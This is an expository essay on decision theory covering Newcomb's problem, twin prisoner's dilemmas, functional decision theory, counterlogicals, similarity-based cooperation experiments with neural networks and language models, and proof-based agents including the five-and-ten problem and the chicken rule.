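The other way is to treat an intervention on the rule as a change in how the source code compiles everywhere. The twin's rule then changes too, so we draw an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. An agent who uses this graph will cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the first graph causal and the second *logical-causal*. They point out that a causal model requires us to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The story of the twins doesn't specify what it means to intervene on a rule.

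### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to classify decision theories by two questions. The first is how the agent calculates expected utility. An evidential reasoner conditions on her choice, a causal reasoner intervenes on it in the physical graph, and a functional reasoner intervenes on it in the logical-causal graph.

The second question is whether she takes account of what she has observed. An *updateful* agent compares acts given her observations. An *updateless* agent compares whole decision rules, ignoring what she has observed, so she acts as she would have committed herself to act in advance. Functional theory in its usual form is updateless, while the usual forms of causal and evidential theory are updateful. If U is utility, D is the act and R is the rule, the usual forms maximise

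- evidential: E[U | D = d, observations];
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations];
- functional: E[U | do(R = r)], in the logical-causal graph.

Observations matter in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if the agent is predicted to leave the thousand on seeing the million. Once an agent sees the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, so even an evidential reasoner takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who reason this way average $11,000, while people whose rule is to leave the thousand whenever they see the million average $990,010.

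| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

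MacDermott and colleagues make the prediction depend on the agent's rule rather than her act. If it depended on her act, the transparent boxes would produce another loop, because her act depends on what she sees in the box, and what she sees depends on the prediction. An agent who left the thousand only when the million was missing would make every such prediction false. There is no loop if the predictor predicts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, because that is a fact about her rule.

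The row for updateless causal theory is the most informative. A follower of this theory chooses a rule instead of an act. She takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems but still defects against her twin, because the twin's rule doesn't depend on hers in the physical graph. The prediction does depend on her rule, but only because MacDermott and colleagues draw the graph that way. Newcomb's story doesn't specify what the predictor examined. If the predictor had worked from her source code before anyone compiled it, the code would be a common cause of her rule and the prediction, just as it is of the twins' rules, and the same theory would recommend taking both boxes.

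The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the graph she needs. For evidential theory, she can record the acts and outcomes of similar agents. For causal theory, she can in principle run a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents, provided no predictor can foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues know of no such method for logical arrows, even in principle. They suggest that updateless evidential theory would probably work as well as functional theory, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to give different advice only in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

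### Spohn's graph with the agent inside it

Spohn tries to justify cooperation without logical arrows. In the usual causal model of a decision, no arrows lead into the agent's act, since she is about to set it herself, so her act is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't affect. On this model, she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Spohn defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years before he changed his mind.

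Spohn now argues that an agent can predict and explain her own acts just as she does other people's, so her graph should include the causes of her acts. If she is rational, her act results from her *decision situation*, meaning the beliefs and desires that make one act best for her. His reflexive decision theory adds a node for the decision situation, with an arrow to the act and possibly arrows to other things.

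The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, shows what the extra node does. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for three hours. She reads your intention with a brain scanner and pays whether or not you drink. The act of drinking makes you ill and earns you nothing, but the decision to drink causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. If you compare decisions instead of acts, you are choosing between being ill with $10,000 and being well without it. Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink and then drink. You can't decide tonight while planning to reconsider tomorrow, because then you would not have decided.

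Newcomb's problem allows two such graphs. In one, the agent's decision situation causes both her act and the prediction, perhaps because the predictor has long observed how she reasons. Spohn says that she should then take one box. In the other, something earlier causes both the prediction and her decision situation. Since she knows what her decision situation is, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, as in the tickle defence, and she should take both boxes. Spohn thinks that it is at least permissible for her to adopt the first graph and regard her choice as one she settled long ago, although she is only now standing in front of the boxes.

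In the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn gives each player a decision situation and draws a double arrow between the two. He says each situation lasts long enough for influence to pass back and forth, so the double arrow isn't a causal loop. No arrow runs from one act to the other. If we remove the decision situations from the graph, the acts remain correlated, and each seems to influence the other. Spohn shows that removing a node can produce an arrow between two variables merely because the removed node affected both. So his dependency equilibria, which seem to require each act to cause the other, require only a common cause.

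### Does a common cause justify cooperating?

Spohn's account removes the suspicion that correlated choices require backward causation or magic. Whether it justifies cooperation depends on when the players decide.

Suppose an agent knows that a machine is about to copy her and that the two copies will play the prisoner's dilemma. If she decides beforehand what the copies will do, and they carry it out, her decision causes both acts. A causal theorist can then agree that she should decide to cooperate.

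But suppose she first hears of the game after the copying. The common cause of the twins' decision situations is then in the past, since it is the person from whom the machine made them both. This is the structure of the second Newcomb graph, where Spohn recommends taking both boxes, and the corresponding choice here is to defect. To avoid this result, he needs the double arrow between the decision situations, but the twins are in sealed rooms, with no channel that the arrow could represent.

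Spohn replies that the players' decision situations can be entangled without communication, and compares them to entangled photons. He says the players should see themselves this way because each can maximise conditional expected utility only if they do. In a dialogue he wrote between himself and a critic, the critic objects that the players seem to be choosing their beliefs for the payoff. Spohn answers that they believe in their common rationality, and that this belief has consequences. That may explain why they would expect each other to cooperate, but it doesn't establish a physical influence between the rooms.

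The critic also asks why an entangled player would not break free, since she would gain by doing so. Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all". In the toxin case, breaking the commitment would defeat the agent's own plan, but here it appears to harm only the other player. In the end, Spohn insists only that the players *may* represent themselves as entangled, which is much weaker than showing that a causal reasoner must cooperate.

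Spohn's double arrow and the logical arrow of MacDermott and colleagues share a weakness because both are assumptions made by the modeller. MacDermott and colleagues take the agent's point of view, so they draw their arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. From the twin's point of view, it would point the other way. If two people disagree about a physical arrow, they can intervene on one variable and watch the other, but nobody knows what the corresponding experiment would be for a logical arrow.

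There is a clear reason to draw the logical arrow for exact copies. It is harder to know what to draw if a programmer edits one twin so that it breaks ties differently, or if a stranger reaches the same answer by another method. We can apply the rules for causal graphs only after we have drawn the arrows. An agent who applies these rules correctly will conclude that she should cooperate with the stranger if she has drawn an arrow between the stranger's rule and her own, and that she should defect if she hasn't.

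## Do agents depend on each other because they run the same computation?

Yudkowsky and Soares extend their example of two calculators on Earth to an imagined one built by aliens on the far side of the universe. It would show the same answer to 6288 + 1048 as a calculator on Earth, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. A function assigns one output to each input. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both systems *subjunctively depends* on that function.

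On this definition, each system depends on the function, and neither has to affect the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say they treat functions as objects only to simplify the explanation, and they take no position on whether such objects exist. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that the twins' algorithms depend on each other, and that copies of one function give the same result "for logical rather than causal reasons". If they are right, the choices of twins in sealed rooms can depend on each other even with no channel between the twins and no common cause.

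### Choosing an output instead of an act

A follower of functional decision theory chooses the output a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

V is the agent's payoff, P is her probabilities, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. The node FDT(P, G, x) in that graph represents the output of her decision procedure when its inputs are P, G and x. She intervenes on this node, whereas a causal reasoner would intervene on the node for her physical act.

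The agent can use the formula without knowing the value of her output, because she needs only a name for it. The formula looks circular because the graph contains a node whose name refers to the graph, but the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

In the twins' graph, the output node has an arrow to each twin's act, so setting the output changes both acts and the agent cooperates. The agent still cooperates if the twin's hardware has an occasional fault, just as an evidential reasoner still cooperates with an opponent who matches him 90% of the time.

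### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

Nobody could make a function return a different output for the same input, even though someone could physically force a person to cooperate. If the agent's procedure returns cooperation in her situation, that is as fixed as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate defection, she has to suppose that the procedure returns defection, which is mathematically impossible. A conditional that begins with such a supposition is a *counterlogical*, which philosophers also call a counterpossible.

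She might try to avoid this by asking what would happen if she used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who runs through a list of other functions and copies the best one. This doesn't help her in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function she really uses. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she must suppose that the predictor's model of her own function behaves like a model of the other function, which brings back the impossible supposition.

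On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every counterlogical is true. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its supposition holds. The supposition of a counterlogical holds in no possible world, so there is no world in which the consequent could fail. "If my procedure returned defection, my twin would defect" is therefore true, but so is "if my procedure returned defection, my twin would cooperate". The agent concludes that defecting would give her 1 and also that it would give her 3, so she can't compare it with cooperating.

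In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) reaches a similar result by looking at how mathematicians argue. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. Since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, a functional reasoner who reasoned this way would have to accept that if her theory recommended two boxes, the second would contain a round square. An agent that reasons by formal proof about its own output faces a related problem.

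Many philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds, in which some mathematical falsehoods are true, and considering the closest one. Some counterlogicals are then false, as we would like. But these philosophers have to specify what else is true in such worlds. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337. If 6288 + 1049 were still 7337, adding one more would make no difference. If it became 7338, the error would spread to other sums. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines the closest world where a false sum is true as one without atoms or anything of value.

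To avoid this, a functional theorist has to suppose that one function returns a different output while the rest of mathematics stays the same. This resembles Lewis's small miracle, except that it has to happen everywhere the function runs rather than in one brain. So to decide which impossible world is closest, the theorist has to assume that the twins' outputs change together.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's procedure returned something else, and that people already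 answer such questions fairly well.

The comparison is fair for an agent who is still deliberating, because her output is an open question for her, as the conjecture is for mathematicians. It is weaker for an agent who is nearly certain what she will do, but Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to her too. They also take the graph of logical dependencies as given. Like MacDermott and colleagues, they know of no method for discovering it, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem is only partly technical, because people who disagree about the twins also disagree about what a correct graph would contain.

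### Moving probability to the nearest worlds

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek states functional decision theory using *imaging*. Imaging on a proposition moves the probability of each world where it is false to the nearest world where it is true, whereas conditioning discards the worlds where it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In Kocurek's version, a causal reasoner images on the proposition that she performs an act, while a functional reasoner images on the proposition that her decision algorithm gives that act the highest value.

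Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that both twins will defect and a 40% chance that both will cooperate. The table shows what happens when she supposes cooperation and how she then values each act.

| Method | Where the 60% goes | Chance that the twin cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on her act | discarded | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Imaging on her act | she cooperates alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
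| Imaging on her algorithm's output | both cooperate | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row we use Lewis's idea of nearness, and in the third we assume that the twins' outputs change together. Imaging is a rule for reassigning probabilities once we know which worlds are nearest, but it doesn't determine which ones are.

Kocurek argues that people seldom need counterlogicals. "My decision algorithm" can name the particular function I use or describe whichever function I happen to use. On the second reading, "my algorithm returns defection" is contingent, since I could have used another algorithm. Schwarz had already asked why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits people, who rarely know their own algorithm, while the first may suit an artificial agent that can read its source code.

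He says the second reading still gives the answers that functional theorists want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. This is plausible if the predictor examined the agent's algorithm, since a different algorithm would have led to a different prediction. The twins are a harder case because a change to the algorithm would have affected both of them only if it came before the copying. An agent who adopts the second reading must therefore decide how far back to imagine the change, just as Lewis had to.

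The first reading avoids that choice, but it conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's 1997 principle that every possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible one is. Under this principle, an agent who supposes a different output should imagine having a different algorithm before she imagines that a mathematical falsehood is true. She has to reject the principle to keep her algorithm fixed.

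Schwarz also objects that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. When the agent supposes that her procedure returns defection, she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But the axioms imply that it returns cooperation, and classical probability theory doesn't allow her to be certain of them while rejecting something they entail.

Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the agent's logical words, such as "not", from the theorist's. An agent who supposes a contradiction may give probability 1 to both "A" and "not A" in her own language. The theorist can still describe her state with an ordinary probability function, because the rule that the probabilities of "A" and "not A" add up to 1 applies to the theorist's "not". Kocurek treats the agent's supposition as a change in what her words mean, so the agent works out what would follow if they meant something else.

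This answers the objection about coherence, but Kocurek acknowledges that there are vastly many possible interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings of worlds work best across typical situations. Twins who learned to treat their outputs as linked would get 2 each instead of 1, but that would show only that the habit helps when both have it.

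### Where else is the function running?

Even an agent who knew how to reason about false sums would still have to know which other systems compute the same function she does. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in another notation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them.

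A functional theorist can answer this particular example, because we can work out one display from the other on either interpretation. The same is true if my opponent's machine runs my procedure and then does the opposite. We could say that it computes the opposite function or that someone has swapped the labels on its buttons. Either way, I should expect 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so I should defect.

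MacAskill's more general argument is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's steps, and there are usually many ways to match them. A complicated system may therefore run a great many programs at once. If some process in the American economy matched the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice. To rule this out, she needs an account of which matches count as running the same procedure.

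Other predictors don't seem to run the agent's function. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, a functional reasoner will treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Abram Demski suggested to him that functional theorists could accept the result, and it fits how they treat the smoking lesion.

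MacAskill also describes a series of intermediate cases. In the first, a lesion directly causes both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. In the next, a simple-minded person looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly. The person becomes more sophisticated from case to case, until she models the agent in detail. At some point, a functional reasoner must switch from taking both boxes to taking one, although almost nothing has changed. We could avoid this jump if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, but two systems either compute the same function or they don't.

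### How much has to match?

Suppose one twin sees the number 1 on her door and the other sees 2. They run the same code on different inputs, so their outputs are separate mathematical facts, like the values of 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049. The node in the formula stands for the output on one exact set of inputs, so changing it need not change the other twin's output. A sensible person would link the two outputs because the door number has no bearing on the choice, but they would have to add this link to the graph themselves.

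Schwarz raises the same difficulty for different decisions. Suppose the theory recommends one act in one problem and another act in a second. If we imagine a different recommendation in the first problem, does the recommendation in the second change too? If so, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

Different code can also produce the same outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, so they care about which function the systems compute. But a match on one input can't be enough, because a machine that always cooperates would match a cooperating agent in this game and would still have cooperated if the agent had defected. Requiring a match on every input seems too strict, because two agents could reason identically about the prisoner's dilemma and differently about chess.

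### A twin that breaks ties differently

Suppose a program compares the values of cooperating and defecting, and returns the act with the higher value. If the values are equal, it cooperates. A programmer copies the program and changes one line, so that the copy defects when the values are equal.

| Result of the comparison | Original | Edited copy | Original's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating is better | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
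| Equal values | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| Defecting is better | defects | defects | 1 |

The two programs compute different functions, because they return different outputs in a tie. If only an exact match counts, the original should treat the edited copy as an unrelated program and defect. That seems too strict, since the edited line affects the output only in a tie.

We might say instead that both programs depend on their shared comparison. If the original supposes that it defects, the comparison must have favoured defecting, so the copy defects too and the original gets 1. If the original supposes that it cooperates, either cooperating was better or there was a tie. If it then gives a tie weight t, cooperating is worth 2(1 − t), which is more than 1 if t is below 1/2.

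The edited copy is uncertain about the original's choice only if it defects. If the copy cooperates, the original does too, and the copy gets 2. If the copy defects, it gets 3 if there was a tie, because the original then cooperates, and 1 otherwise. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + 2t, where t is now the weight of a tie given that the copy defects. Cooperating is better if this weight is also below 1/2.

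A programmer would probably say that t is tiny because ties are rare, but that estimate rests on a statistical fact about many games. The original wants to know what would have been true in this game if a fixed calculation had come out differently, and only one row of the table is mathematically possible. If it weights the other rows by observed frequencies, it relies on the same kind of evidence as an evidential reasoner. A stranger who reaches the same answer by another method may not even share a comparison with the original that we could vary.

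Levinstein and Soares allow an inexact match, describing the twin as running the agent's algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. They acknowledge that a full statement of their theory would require accounts of similarity between algorithms and of counterlogicals, and they leave both to future work.

### Should the agent act on the link?

MacAskill and Schwarz also think that functional theory gives bad advice when it is clear which systems run the agent's function. In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor ran a simulation of you, predicted that you would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion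 cases, and a note from her explains all this.

A functional reasoner takes the left box, reasoning that if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb. Causal and evidential reasoners pay the $100. MacAskill argues that an agent who knows exactly what will result from each act should choose the act with the best result, and that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

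Functional theorists can defend their choice by comparing rules, as we did with the termite letter. People whose rule is to take the left box almost always find it safe and pay nothing, while people whose rule is to take the right box pay $100. Most of us would choose the left-box rule before the prediction is made, because its one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death is far smaller than risks we take every day. People disagree about whether this still matters to someone who can see the bomb.

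Schwarz imagines a woman who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since she is already being blackmailed, but admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

A commenter on Schwarz's post said that if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, a person who would refuse never receives the threat, and if the blackmailer can make mistakes, she still benefits more often than she suffers. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He also said the test should be which theory does better across a wide range of problems, however they came about, and rejected average success across a population as the test. Another defender suggested that someone who refuses is probably a hypothetical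 version of herself in an unlikely world, so her refusal helps the real one, but Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real.

His next case, which has no predictor, concerns a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he might never have been born. He follows the theory too, so he has children and is miserable, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. The shared procedure links him to his father as it links the twins, but acting on that link only makes his life worse.

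Schwarz also argues that we can get agents to cooperate without subjunctive dependence. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, joint cooperation is worth 4 to her, cooperation by only one twin is worth 3, and joint defection is worth 2. Whatever her twin does, she gains 1 by cooperating, so even a causal reasoner cooperates. An engineer who wants to build successful agents therefore need not use functional theory, though this doesn't tell us what selfish twins should do.

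### Players who see how different they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues model two designers who each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with some random error. Changing one policy changes the number the other receives, so the designers are in an ordinary strategic situation and a causal reasoner can accept the analysis. Because the number measures degrees of difference, near-copies don't have to count as either the same or different.

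Suppose each designer chooses a threshold for her policy. Each policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. A policy cooperates if its number is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

Now suppose one designer lowers her threshold by a small amount d. The distance rises by d, so her policy defects with probability 2d and the other designer's policy defects with probability d. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 when the other defects, so she gains 2d and loses 2d. She therefore has no reason to lower her threshold, and joint cooperation is a Nash equilibrium between the designers. If the payoff for joint cooperation were more than 2, with the other payoffs adjusted to match, she would lose by lowering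 it.

How much the policies can cooperate depends on the error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with these payoffs and a bell-shaped error, both designers choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and that threshold is no higher than the most common error. A normally distributed error is below its most common value half the time, so the policies cooperate in at most half of their games.

Their folk theorem is that some measure of difference supports an outcome in equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least her *minimax payoff*. This is the lowest payoff that the other player can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, it is 1.

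In the proof, each designer submits a policy that plays its part in the desired outcome if the number is 0 and otherwise holds the other player to her minimax payoff. The number is 0 if both designers submit these policies and 1 if either submits something else, so any designer who changes her policy triggers the punishment.

This allows some odd outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, with payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. The measure used to construct this outcome hardly measures similarity, since it is 0 for two different policies and 1 for two copies of the same policy.

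Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for more sensible measures. It assumes that the measure treats the players alike, that it rates no policy as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it, and that a high value gives little information about the other policy. It also assumes that the game is symmetric and that each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Under these assumptions, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium (one where no outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other) gives both players the same payoff, and no other equilibrium is better for either of them.

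They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In the more complicated prisoner's dilemma they used, each action is a curve, and the closer a player's curve is to a target, the more she cooperates. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The two networks took turns adjusting their policies, each to improve its own payoff against the other.

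In 26 runs that started from random policies, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26. This makes sense because a network gains nothing by cooperating unless the other's behaviour already depends on the measure of difference. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and random opponents. In 26 of these runs, the networks then settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

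The pretraining gave the networks a good start, but they quickly unlearned some of their cooperation when they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues add that practice against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise a well-trained opponent that will exploit it.

### Language models that receive a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models such a number directly. The paper also defines an equilibrium for similar players, in which a player who considers switching expects the other to switch too with probability b and otherwise to stay put. If both players start out cooperating, b is how much her cooperating raises the other's chance of cooperating, so under the standard payoffs b again has to be above 1/2 for her to keep cooperating. Kundu and colleagues say that a causal theorist who regards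 the similarity as mere correlation would still defect.

In one experiment, nine models were told how similar they were to the other player, at levels from 0% to 100%, and each model made ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten decisions, but never cooperated at higher similarity levels.

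Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same act. They then had to decide what the other player would do if the choices weren't linked. Most often they assumed that the other player would defect, in which case cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever the model did, which raises the threshold to 75%. The score alone doesn't determine which assumption is right.

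The source of the score also had little effect on the models' responses. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from various tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified similarity in random sequences as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

In another test, the models rated how similar they were after reading each other's answers and explanations. On very difficult exam questions, they rated themselves as highly similar even though their answers often differed. When they played using scores based on their actual agreement on those questions, they averaged 1.02 points, close to the 1 point a player gets when both defect. With their own inflated ratings, they averaged 1.62. They did better with the less accurate scores because both players relied on them,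 but a player who ignored the score and defected would have done better still against an opponent that relied on it.

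## Why can an agent not deduce what would follow from each of its actions?

Functional decision theory needs a graph showing which outputs depend on which, and nobody knows how to find one. An agent that could read its own program and a complete description of its world might not need the graph, because it could search for a proof of what follows from each action. The proof would take into account any twin or predictor that affected the result. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss both graphs and proof search as ways to reason about what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do.

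*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who stands outside his world and can try out different actions as inputs to it, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Because Emmy's action is a fact about her world, a complete description of that world already implies it.

### Searching for proofs

A few people developed the proposal on online forums between about 2009 and 2012. Wei Dai started it with *updateless decision theory* (UDT), whose agents judge each decision rule by supposing that their algorithm always follows it. Vladimir Nesov added the idea, described in *Controlling constant programs*, of an agent controlling a program that takes no inputs. Vladimir Slepnev turned these ideas into a definite algorithm in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

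Slepnev's world is a program that returns a payoff, and his agent is a smaller program that the world runs along the way. Both are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

agent() = a → world() = u.

When the search ends, the agent returns the action a matched with the largest payoff u it has found. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

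For the twins, the world program runs the agent twice and looks up the payoff. Short proofs that don't depend on how the agent works show that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box for the same reason. If the other player runs different code that always gives the same output as the agent's, the agent can use that fact too, as long as there is a short enough proof of it. Nobody has to decide whether the two programs count as "the same", which was the difficulty with a stranger who reaches the same answer by another method.

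The problem is that in arithmetic, "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so a statement about what the agent gets from an act it doesn't take is true whatever payoff it mentions. Suppose the first act yields 1,000 and the second yields 5, and the agent takes the second. Then "if the agent takes the first act, it gets 1" is just as true as "if the agent takes the first act, it gets 1,000". An agent that relied on truth alone would have no reason to prefer one statement to the other. Slepnev's agent relies on what it can prove, which is a narrower test.

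He also argues that the agent won't prove two different payoffs for the same act. Suppose it did. Together, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take that act, so any payoff would follow from taking it, including one larger than every other. The agent would then choose the act for that payoff, contradicting what it had proved. If arithmetic is consistent, this can't happen, so the agent finds only one payoff for each act. But the argument assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the larger payoff, so it doesn't apply to an agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each act.

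### Five and ten

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows what can go wrong. Let □P mean "there is a proof of P in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If □P → P is provable, then P is provable.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because □P → P only expresses trust in proofs, so we might expect to be able to prove it for every P. When P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove its own consistency either.

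Now put an agent in front of a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and let it take one. It searches for a proof of any statement that assigns a payoff to each act, and acts on the first one it finds. Let P be the statement

(agent takes 5 → payoff is 5) and (agent takes 10 → payoff is 0).

Suppose there is a proof of P, and the search reaches it before any rival proof. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. The first half of P is then true because the agent took the five and got 5. The second half is true because the agent didn't take the ten. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the agent's code and the world's code, so it can be formalized in arithmetic, and □P → P is provable. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

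Everything the agent proved was true, but its proof that taking the ten yields nothing is *spurious*, since that statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

The step from "there is a proof of P" to "the search reaches it first" works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the usual telling blurs the difference between what is provable and what a particular search finds, and that an agent built to look only for a proof of P isn't really trying to maximise anything. The objection is correct about agents in general. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that if the step always worked, the agent could also prove that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

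Benson-Tilsen then describes an agent for which it does work. This agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first for which a proof exists, then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. In the same world, the agent takes the five-dollar bill if it checks 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten, but takes the ten if it checks 10 first for both.

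Another program can also impose the order in which an agent considers proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some act is best. A malicious program can search for the spurious proof and ignore all others. Because the agent would act on that proof and so make its conclusion true, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. The agent's check won't reject the proof, because it is valid.

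An agent could easily avoid the five-and-ten problem itself by replacing itself in the world program with a program that always takes the five, then with one that always takes the ten, and comparing the results. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would give the right payoffs when only the act matters, but he wants agents that can use deduction to recognise other copies of themselves. To use the replacement method against a twin, an agent would first have to find the twin in the world program and replace it too, and finding the twin is what the agent was supposed to use proofs for.

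### The chicken rule

Nesov fixed this by adding a step before the agent compares any payoffs. For each act *a*, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't do *a*, and if it can, it does *a* immediately. People call this the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's version appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

If arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent never has to apply this seemingly self-destructive rule. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would cause it to take the ten, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists.

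In the problem of the five and the ten, arithmetic can prove the correct statement that taking the ten pays 10 directly from the world's code. If it could also prove P, it would prove two different payoffs for taking the ten, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. Under the chicken rule, the agent would then take the ten and get 10, making the second half of P false. A proof of P no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

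An agent can get the same protection from a well-chosen search order. If it checks the highest possible payoff first, then any act it could prove it won't take would appear to have that payoff, and the agent would take an act it had proved it wouldn't take. Benson-Tilsen proves that for his class of agents, this is the only search order that guarantees the best result in every world. He doesn't much like it, though, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule from its own code if it could.

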